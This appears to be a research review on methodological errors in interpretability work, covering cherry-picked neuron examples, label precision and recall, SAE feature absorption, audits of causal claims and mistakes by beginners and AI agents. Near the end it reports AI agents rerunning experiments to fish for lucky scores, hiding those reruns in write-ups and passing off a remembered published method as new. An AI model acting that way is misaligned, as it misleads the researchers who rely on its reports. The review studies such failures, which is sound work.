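To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of cases for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. The similar results for neurons and random directions are unsurprising, because these "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's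 output rather than neurons inside an MLP.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences along a direction differ from one dataset to another. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top ten sentences tend to resemble one another whether or not the direction has a meaning. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. In 38% of the random sets, one annotator found a pattern and the other did not.

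Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. In any single dataset, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, with the token becoming more (or less) common as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

The figures come from a small, old model, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is today. The advice to test an explanation on several datasets has held up better, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) extended the warning to simplified versions of models. Later work also suggests that a unit showing different patterns on different datasets may still have a single function. For example, the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found for "John" responds to text about password cracking and about the Gospels, but promotes the same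 token in both cases.

### A "previous-token head" on ordinary text

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gave this label to head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M, in its account of how the model identifies indirect objects. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues began to doubt the label when an AI agent analysing the same circuit did not consistently find this pattern (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). They checked the head on 150 samples from the Pile, a large text dataset, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

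Five examples chosen at random would probably have exposed the problem. The chance that all five fit the label is

$$0.42^5 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1.3%. But 42% of 150 is 63, so an author who chose freely would have 63 confirming samples to pick from, enough for about 7 million different sets of five. The author would not even need to search for long. Someone who read random samples and kept only the ones that fit would collect five after about 12 on average.

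The retest does not show that the original analysis was wrong. The 2024 paper studied only sentences about people giving things to each other. It kept a head if the head scored above 10% on a test of its supposed function and ablating it hurt performance on the task. A head can pass both tests and still attend elsewhere most of the time. And 42% is far above chance, since a head that chose at random among 50 earlier tokens would pick the previous one 2% of the time. A fair description would be "often attends to the previous token, and matters for this task", but the short label leaves out both qualifications.

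The category itself seems sound. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared versions of the tiny Pythia-14M trained from several random seeds, and found that heads with this pattern emerged at roughly similar points in training in each.

### What a list of top examples leaves out

A label such as "fires on days of the week" makes two predictions. When the unit fires, the text should contain a day of the week, and when the text contains a day of the week, the unit should fire. Precision and recall measure how often each prediction holds:

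$$\text{precision} = \frac{\#(\text{fires and concept present})}{\#(\text{fires})}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\#(\text{fires and concept present})}{\#(\text{concept present})}.$$

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 passages, of which 400 contain the concept, and the concept appears in 2,000 passages in total. The unit's precision is 40% and its recall is 20%. The 20 passages with the highest activations could still all contain the concept. They are a poor guide to precision because they leave out the 980 weaker activations. They give no information about recall because they include no passages where the unit doesn't fire.

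*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The last column is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
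| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looked only at the images that activate the neuron would rate "animal" as highly as "pet", because the error in "animal" appears only in images that don't activate the neuron.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test of 18 scoring methods. They took correct labels and made them too broad, by randomly doubling the number of inputs that counted as containing the concept. A sound score should then fall. The score based only on strongly activating inputs never did. The correlation between label and activation fell for 99.9% of units when the researchers sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when half of the sample consisted of top activations. Five methods passed both this test and its opposite, in which labels became too narrow. One of them is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

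$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The mixture of top and random inputs matters because researchers have used it widely. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bad explanation can get a perfect score this way. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts does, so the test will almost never include the case that the explanation gets wrong.

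Huang and colleagues retested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the team put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations (recall, as the term is used here), but only 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted the explanations (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the explanation as predicting the neuron. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations had therefore captured something, but a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday", missed "Thursday" and also fired on "Philadelphia".

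### Latents with holes in them

Low recall in SAE latents sometimes has a systematic cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies latents that seem to detect a word's first letter, a concept that is easy to check. One latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe correctly classifies it as starting with S.

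Another latent fires on "short" instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on this token, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction before ablating it.

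"A is for Absorption" describes feature absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for "starts with S", fails to fire on a word like "short" because a more specific latent also represents the general feature. The paper traces this to the penalty for using many latents at once, which can also favour a "blue square" latent over separate ones for colour and shape. Every "short" starts with S, so if the "short" latent's direction includes "starts with S", it can rebuild the activation alone, and the SAE scores better with the general latent off. In an artificial dataset with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present.

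Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires that the main latents not fire at all and that a single other latent dominate, and it doesn't work in Gemma's later layers. A latent used as an alarm for deception could seem reliable because it fires on most examples, yet miss one particular kind.

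Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall without relying on a written label. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

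The failures were not due to flaws in the new texts. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, close to the 83% for the real examples themselves. Tian and colleagues say "many" interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but the figure is 82 of 1,347, or about 6%. The share may be higher across the whole SAE, because their filters removed almost four-fifths of the sampled latents, including rare ones and ones that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

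### Choosing easy tasks

Authors can also favour their method before the experiment begins, by choosing a task on which it is likely to work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls the study of small models and tasks under ideal conditions "streetlight interpretability". Sharkey and colleagues warn that this favours methods that do well only in simple cases, and note that evaluations on tasks the authors did not hand-pick are still relatively uncommon. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. Research is no longer limited to small models, since the recent work on neurons covered models with more than 30 billion parameters. Narrow tasks are harder to avoid, because patching works best on short prompts with one right answer and a closely matched alternative.

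Even within one kind of task, the choice of test items can change the result. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much they contributed when two Pythia models recalled facts. With facts selected separately for each model, the top head was in layer 12 of the 1.4-billion-parameter model and layer 4 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With an easier set shared between the models, the top heads were in layers 23 and 16, respectively. A study that used only one of these sets could have reported a single fact-recall head without any sign that the other set would give a different one.

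Most circuit analyses also cover a single model, often at a single point in its training, according to *Position*, a 2026 paper that calls for more study of training dynamics. Labels on individual heads can fail to hold at other points. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that one head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Yet the algorithm for identifying indirect objects stayed much the same through training, and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In this case, the description of the algorithm generalised better than the labels on its parts. The paper covers only one family of models and a few simple tasks, and it warns that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

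### What would count against cherry-picking

The most direct evidence for an explanation is a random sample printed in full, including the cases that don't fit. But if a unit rarely fires, a random sample of ordinary text will contain almost no activations, so the author needs two samples. One should come from all the inputs on which the unit fires, weakly or strongly, to estimate precision, and the other from inputs that contain the concept, whether or not the unit fires, to estimate recall.

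These samples don't need to be huge, but five cases are too few to show that a label is reliable. If five random cases all fit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. With thirty random cases and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

When examples are not chosen at random, stating the selection rule lets readers judge them. Readers who know that the examples are the ten highest activations in a dataset, for instance, can give them less weight. An explicit rule can still be a bad one. Scoring only the first 20 examples in a file, as one AI agent did in a case discussed later, gives a biased result if the file is sorted.

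Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on data that was not used to write it, which guards against labels that fit only the original examples. The test should also include data from a different source. Held-out Quora questions would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, because they would probably have included more questions about songs.

Finally, authors should report how many units they examined and how many had no clear pattern. In the BERT study, two annotators agreed on a pattern in 14% of random sets. At that rate, an author who inspected 100 meaningless units would find about 14 that looked meaningful, more than enough to fill a figure in a paper. The 14% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 29 sets, but researchers could measure the rate in their own study by mixing random sets in with the real ones and hiding which are which.

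### When one example is enough

One good example can prove that something exists. The latent that misses "short" is enough to show that an SAE latent can look like a detector for a concept and fail on an ordinary instance of it. Because such an example has to be solid, Chanin and colleagues backed it with ablations. They then measured absorption across many SAEs before saying how widespread it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise followed neuron 221 with a blind test of randomly chosen neurons.

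A vivid example is also a reasonable start to an investigation. Despite their criticism, Huang and colleagues say that automatic explanations can be useful for exploring hypotheses. At that stage, a researcher is deciding what to test next, and a wrong guess does little harm as long as the write-up presents it as a guess.

Haklay and colleagues checked the head behind the 42% result because their agent's findings disagreed with its published label. Similar disagreements led them to doubt several of the 40 "value fetcher" heads in another circuit. Their results show that some published labels do not hold up well on more inputs, but we can't use them to estimate what share of labels would fail, because the heads were not picked at random.

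## How often the mistakes occur in published papers and beginners' work

Researchers usually retest results that somebody already doubts, so retests cannot show how often papers make conceptual mistakes. Estimating that rate would require choosing papers without regard to whether they are wrong, deciding beforehand what counts as a mistake, and having several people apply the rule to the full texts. No published study appears to have done all of this on a large scale. The closest attempts cover between 4 and 30 papers, and they mostly record what authors reported, not whether the conclusions were right.

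### An audit of causal claims

The largest attempt is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment's result to support a causal claim. For example, a patch supports the claim that a component carries some information only if the patch did not open a route that the network normally leaves unused. In econometrics, readers expect anyone who claims that a policy caused an outcome to state such conditions near the start. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same and propose five disclosure rules.

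They first picked ten papers by hand from several lines of research. One coder assessed each paper on four questions:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | 2 make an explicit causal claim without giving its basis, 8 an implicit one |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Did the authors run a test that could have counted against the claim? | 0 a full test, 3 a partial one, 7 none |
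| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The last question is about "validation metric substitution", which the first section introduced. The two papers that avoided it were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu infer that authors separate scores from assumptions only when they are writing about that separation. The result in the first row depends on the coder's judgement that "causal intervention" was not a causal claim when it only named a method. If those uses were counted as causal claims, three of the eight implicit claims would become explicit.

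Two people independently labeled a second sample of 30 papers using the same rubric. Neither found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any paper. Both judged that a validation score stood in for such assumptions in 19 papers, and they disagreed about another seven.

By the lower count, substitution occurred in all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that the literature on interpretability illusions has made people who use patching more careful. That is plausible, but seven papers are a small sample.

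### How far the coders agreed

Two coders will agree on some papers by luck, especially if they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had handed out labels at random in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a paper discloses its assumptions, $p_o$ was 0.57 and kappa was 0.26. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

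$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.57 - 0.26}{1 - 0.26} \approx 0.42.$$

The coders therefore agreed on 17 of the 30 papers, when luck alone would have produced agreement on about 13. The same calculation for all four questions gives:

| Question | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
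| Test that could count against the claim | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Validation score standing in for assumptions | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The last two rows have the same raw agreement, but kappa is lower for the final row because the coders used one label so often that they would have agreed on most papers by chance.

Lin and Liu also report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is lower when coders use labels in different proportions. For disclosure it was only 0.14. No paper received the top label, which leaves "partial" and "none". With two labels, these figures are possible only if all 13 disagreements went the same way, with the same coder seeing partial disclosure where the other saw none. That looks like a difference in definition rather than carelessness, and Lin and Liu explain that the two coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as disclosing an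 assumption.

Lin and Liu argue that this ambiguity strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. They have a point, but a rubric that specified how to treat remarks on limitations would also have removed much of the disagreement. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the settled labels was barely better than chance on disclosure (kappa 0.08) and somewhat higher on substitution (kappa 0.25). Lin and Liu therefore treat the 19 to 26 as a sign of a pattern, not as an estimate of how common it is.

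### What an abstract can show

The 0 of 30 is the weaker of the two findings, although they call it the robust one. The coders of this sample saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and line of research. Abstracts hardly ever list section headings, so the coders would have recorded no dedicated section whether or not the papers had one.

Lin and Liu disclose that they coded the papers from their abstracts, and they defend this by saying that readers and reviewers see the abstract first. That is a good reason to audit abstracts, but it doesn't justify their statement that none of the 30 papers contains such a section. They are using evidence about abstracts to support a claim about full papers, which is similar to the mistake they criticise in other papers. The substitution count has a milder form of the same problem. An abstract has room for a headline score but seldom for the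 conditions behind it, so part of the count may reflect how short abstracts are.

The coder did search the main text of the first ten papers, so 0 of 10 is the better-supported figure. If those ten had been a random sample, the true share of papers with a dedicated section could have been as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. They were not a random sample, and Lin and Liu say they cannot estimate prevalence from them. The true share is still probably close to zero, because the heading comes from econometrics and few people in interpretability have had a reason to use it.

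A paper can lack an assumptions section and still reach correct conclusions. Authors may discuss their assumptions under another heading, or leave out assumptions that happen to be true. They may also list every assumption and be wrong about one of them.

### The audit compared with the papers it describes

Several of the audited papers appear in earlier sections, so we can check how Lin and Liu describe them. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, but the published circuit has 26 heads.

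The coding of that paper is a bigger problem than the number. Lin and Liu recorded no test that could count against the paper's claim. This seems wrong, because Wang and colleagues ran a completeness test on their own circuit and reported that it failed. The worst sets of heads produced a discrepancy of up to 87% of the original logit difference. They say in their introduction that the circuit fails the most challenging tests, and they also list checks on two types of head that they left out for lack of time.

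The problem comes partly from Lin and Liu's rubric, which lists "circuit completeness" among the assumptions that patching studies need and completeness among the scores that authors use in place of assumptions. In this case, the completeness score does test the completeness assumption, but only for the sets of heads that the researchers tried.

Lin and Liu also complain that Wang and colleagues never addressed the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. But Makelov and colleagues published their paper a year after Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study. Their concern was also about patching a single direction of an activation, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced what whole heads send to later components.

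Lin and Liu also describe the work of Makelov and colleagues inconsistently. They write in one passage that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only driver of the effect, and in another that Makelov and colleagues showed it might not be. The second description is right, since Makelov and colleagues explain in their abstract that the effect can come from a dormant pathway.

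A third case is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study that helped popularise sparse autoencoders. It examined a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP, although Lin and Liu say it attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2. They also say it assumed its features were atomic (not divisible into simpler ones) and monosemantic (each standing for one concept), and they coded it as neither stating its assumptions nor testing them.

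Bricken and colleagues were more careful than that in the original. They say they don't believe their features are completely monosemantic, and they take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. They also report that one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three when they enlarged the dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, which is evidence that latents aren't atomic.

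Their tests included training an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the early control mentioned in the discussion of random transformers. They also switched latents off, or held them at high values, to see whether the output changed as expected from the labels. The study reports that its main dictionary recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss, but it advises taking such figures "with a significant grain of salt".

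"Partial" would be a fairer label for this paper on disclosure, testing and substitution. If the coder had made that change and also given the indirect-object study credit for its completeness test, the number of papers with no test would fall from seven to five, and the number with no statement of assumptions from four to three. It would still be true that no paper has a dedicated section. Lin and Liu released their evidence for each paper, so anyone can redo the coding. But each of these three descriptions contains at least one factual error, so readers should check the other entries before relying on them.

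### Smaller audits

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made an earlier and smaller count. To avoid choosing examples that suited the argument, Casper took every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and Casper judged that none evaluated its method in a way that would convince an engineer who wanted to use it:

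- A paper on how training images influence a generative model used no baselines or benchmarks.
- A mostly theoretical paper on a logical language for describing models included experiments only on how fast queries ran on decision trees.
- A paper on vision transformers presented its saliency maps as obviously better than other methods' maps, on the strength of pictures that Casper found unconvincing.
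- A paper on training networks to give clearer saliency maps compared its method with a random baseline but not with comparable earlier methods.

Casper's standard was practical usefulness, so a paper could fail it without claiming anything false. A search of titles also misses papers that study the inside of networks but don't have the search term in their titles. The review is mainly of historical interest because it shows that complaints about weak baselines and evaluation by eye predate most current research on language models. Casper admitted to relying on weak evaluation in an earlier paper too.

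In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) asked a much narrower question, which was whether papers that ablate a single SAE latent report the token position where they measure the effect. A latent is active at many tokens, so researchers have to choose a position, and they usually choose the token where the latent is most active. Noël looked at five such papers and concluded that none reports the position. Unlike Lin and Liu, Noël consistently distinguishes what papers report from what researchers did, noting that authors may have applied controls without describing them. An earlier draft of Noël's own paper also omitted the position.

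"None" is slightly too strong, because two of the five studies are exceptions. Noël's table records that one measured at a single hand-picked token. In the other, Bricken and colleagues say that they set a latent to zero throughout a passage and recorded the change in loss at each token.

Noël also measured whether the omission found in the audit matters. The experiment used six SAEs trained from the same starting weights, so that a given latent could be compared across all six. On Gemma-2-2B, only 13.9% of latents were most active at the same token in two SAEs, against 3.5% expected by chance. When Noël measured each latent's effect at the token where it was most active in that SAE, 7.6% of the variation in effects appeared to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. That figure fell to about zero when the effects were measured at a shared token. On a second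 model, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared token.

Dividing each ablation's effect on the output by the size of the change it made to the residual stream also reversed a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest latents of one SAE with similarly rare latents of a random dictionary. Ablating the SAE latents had 0.68 times as large an effect as ablating the random ones in raw terms, but 1.69 times as large an effect after the division. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same latents. Unless a paper states which measure it used, readers can't tell which way the comparison went.

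The paper also records how many of its findings failed before publication. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and disproved two proposed mechanisms. The mechanisms that held up on 96 sequences of text failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant, held in subsets of the data and come with an explanation. Most researchers don't publish such a tally, so nobody knows whether this one is typical.

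The evidence on replication consists of little more than single cases. Noël rebuilt a detector for latents that respond to one particular token, following the specification in one of the five papers, and found only 41% to 44% as many such latents as the paper reported. The cause is unknown, and the discrepancy does not affect that paper's causal claim.

Other critics give examples instead of counts. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often report purely associational evidence in causal language, and they cite four papers. One is *Towards Monosemanticity*, which also reports interventions. Another is the refusal direction study, which they cite elsewhere as showing that steering vectors can induce refusal. "Purely associational" does not describe either paper as a whole, though Joshi and colleagues may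 have particular claims in mind.

### What a mentor sees in beginners' work

Nobody audits the class projects, blog posts and unfinished drafts that beginners produce, so the main evidence comes from people who supervise them. Neel Nanda, one of the authors of the subspace illusion paper, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. In advice to newcomers, last revised in September 2025, Nanda describes many common mistakes. Several of them make false conclusions more likely:

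- Beginners often become convinced of a research direction before they have learned to recognise a bad one.
- They strain to find a positive result because they think nothing else is worth sharing. Nanda would rather read a well-analysed negative result.
- They show that a method gets decent results instead of showing that it beats the obvious alternatives, or they spend far more effort tuning their own method than tuning the baseline.
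- They overlook dull explanations, such as the possibility that the first MLP matters on every input and has nothing special to do with the prompt under study.

Other mistakes on the list waste effort without making a claim false. Beginners repeat existing work, spend months reading before they write any code, or chase one odd result for too long. They also follow fads after the field has moved on. Nanda's examples of fads include small models trained on algorithmic tasks (research Nanda contributed to) and minor improvements to sparse autoencoders (which Nanda concedes is a more controversial example). Whether a topic is still worth studying is a matter of judgement, and a paper on an unfashionable topic can be sound.

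Nanda also sorts research skills by how quickly a learner gets feedback. A learner whose code crashes finds out within minutes, but feedback on noticing that a result does not support the claim made for it takes weeks. This fits the distinction between bugs and category errors, because nothing crashes when someone reads a probe's accuracy as evidence of a mechanism. A beginner can therefore get quite good at running experiments while still making that mistake.

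Some mistakes fall in between, because they concern how transformers behave but distort results without obvious signs. Nanda advises leaving out the first token when collecting activations for a steering vector, since its activations are often abnormally large. In Noël's results, including the first position lowered the share of variance that a released SAE explained from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than predicting the average every time.

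Experts make these mistakes too. Nanda's example of an untested component comes from a published method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its developers thought it worked because it used a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well. Nanda considers many papers in the field highly misleading or false, and is sure that at least one paper Nanda co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

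This is well-informed testimony, but Nanda doesn't say how many of the 50 made each mistake. They were also an unusual group, because most came through a competitive mentoring programme for AI safety research that requires applicants to do at least 12 hours of original work. About 32 applicants enter a trial phase, and about eight go on to write papers with weekly supervision. In one recent group of eight, five had little previous experience of interpretability, and nearly everyone in recent groups has published at a leading conference. Beginners with a good mentor can evidently produce work that passes review, though its conclusions may still be wrong.

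No published study appears to measure how much more often beginners make conceptual mistakes than experienced researchers do. Workshop reviewers and forum moderators see more beginners' work than any one mentor, but none seems to have published a count of the mistakes. The documented cases don't allow a comparison either, because people mostly retest influential papers, and experienced researchers write most of those. Beginners' failed projects usually disappear without anyone checking them.

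A useful comparison would take random samples of published papers and beginners' work, remove the authors' names, and have several coders match each claim to its evidence in the full text. If beginners made a certain mistake in 50% of papers and experts in 30%, the comparison would need about 90 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if its coders agreed as little as those who judged disclosure for Lin and Liu.

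## Errors observed in research done by AI agents

A research agent is a language model that plans, runs and writes up experiments with little human direction. Agents write papers much faster than people, so even at the same error rate they would produce many more papers with mistakes.

### Submissions and the rules on machine-written papers

arXiv, the main server for sharing papers in computer science, mathematics and physics before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's own account of the rise, gives AI tools as one cause. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two years, according to Avasthi (2026). These figures don't show how many of the papers a model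 wrote. Conferences were growing before agents could write papers: submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science*.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the server still received about 42,000 papers that October. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time that volunteer moderators can spare.

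A second rule, on quality, is a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously machine-generated work, which arXiv announced in May 2026, as 404 Media reported. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if another venue has accepted them first, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This rule catches carelessness, but it would not catch a paper that treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of a mechanism, because such a paper can have real references and correct numbers.

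### An agent that explained six known circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the most direct test of an agent on interpretability. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each part does in six circuits that human researchers had already explained in print. They told the agent which attention heads and MLPs belonged to each circuit, so it did not have to find them. The smallest circuit had 8 heads, and the largest, which tracks which object is in which box, had 64.

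The agent studied one component at a time, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts. In each round that followed, it interpreted the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, which could include activation patching on prompts it wrote itself. For the circuit that identifies indirect objects, for instance, it wrote a sentence ending in "Sarah talked to" to test whether a head responded only to sentences about giving. It made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each analysis of a component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

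For comparison, the researchers had the same model write its explanations in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. Another model, GPT-5, graded both systems by matching each explanation to one of the roles in the original paper. Both came fairly close to the published answers, and the agent did about as well as the single-pass baseline.

The agent's extra experiments may still have been useful. The grading compares only final answers, so an explanation that passed a test on new kinds of sentences scores no higher than one that was never tested that way. Good scores are also easier to get by chance when there are few answers to choose from. One of the six circuits has only two published roles, so a judge that matched explanations at random would be right about half the time.

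### Why matching a published result is weak evidence

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments. Claude listed the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and several other groups by layer and number, and described what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

The agent's work had given little hint of this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and it did not reproduce the published account exactly. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude did not say that it knew the paper, but it could guess an algorithm much like the published one without running anything.

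To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the team corrupted their evidence. Each experiment on the indirect-object circuit returned

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result},$$

so that at $\alpha = 0$ the evidence was intact and at $\alpha = 1$ it was entirely scrambled. A system that merely recited the paper would do equally well at every value. Both systems got much worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so they were using the evidence. At lower values their accuracy hardly changed. Memory may have made up for the noise, or the real pattern may still have been visible through it.

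When an agent could easily have remembered or guessed the published answer, matching it is weak evidence that the agent reasoned soundly. Suppose an agent reasoning soundly from its experiments gives the published answer 80% of the time, and one relying on memory and guesswork gives it 60% of the time. If the two kinds of agent seem equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule a match raises the probability of sound reasoning from 50% to only 57%. If the answer were too recent for the model to have seen and too odd to guess easily, the agent relying on memory and guesswork might give it only 20% of the time, and a match would raise the probability to 80%.

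A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the published label may be wrong. Most benchmarks for research agents have some version of this problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that these benchmarks grade an agent against a standard that exists because a human has already done the work.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts heads together when swaps between them have little effect. They measure this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. On a circuit for completing acronyms, the experts' grouping scored 0.16. The agent's best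 grouping scored 0.30, but its average was −0.02, so reporting only the best run would have made the agent look better than the experts. The test checks only whether heads belong together, so a grouping could pass even if the description of what the heads do is wrong.

### Scores raised by luck

Agents have made related mistakes in other kinds of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

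After adjustment for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeatedly run almost identical training jobs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. The models' transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

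Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they had little effect or that earlier work had already used them. Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. The best of these, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on a partial version of the published one and didn't say so. Claude similarly didn't mention the indirect-object circuit, but only GPT-6 Astra presented what it remembered as a new idea.

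### Sound engineering and weak conclusions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that were still unpublished, to avoid memorised answers. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results on a conference's six-point scale. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

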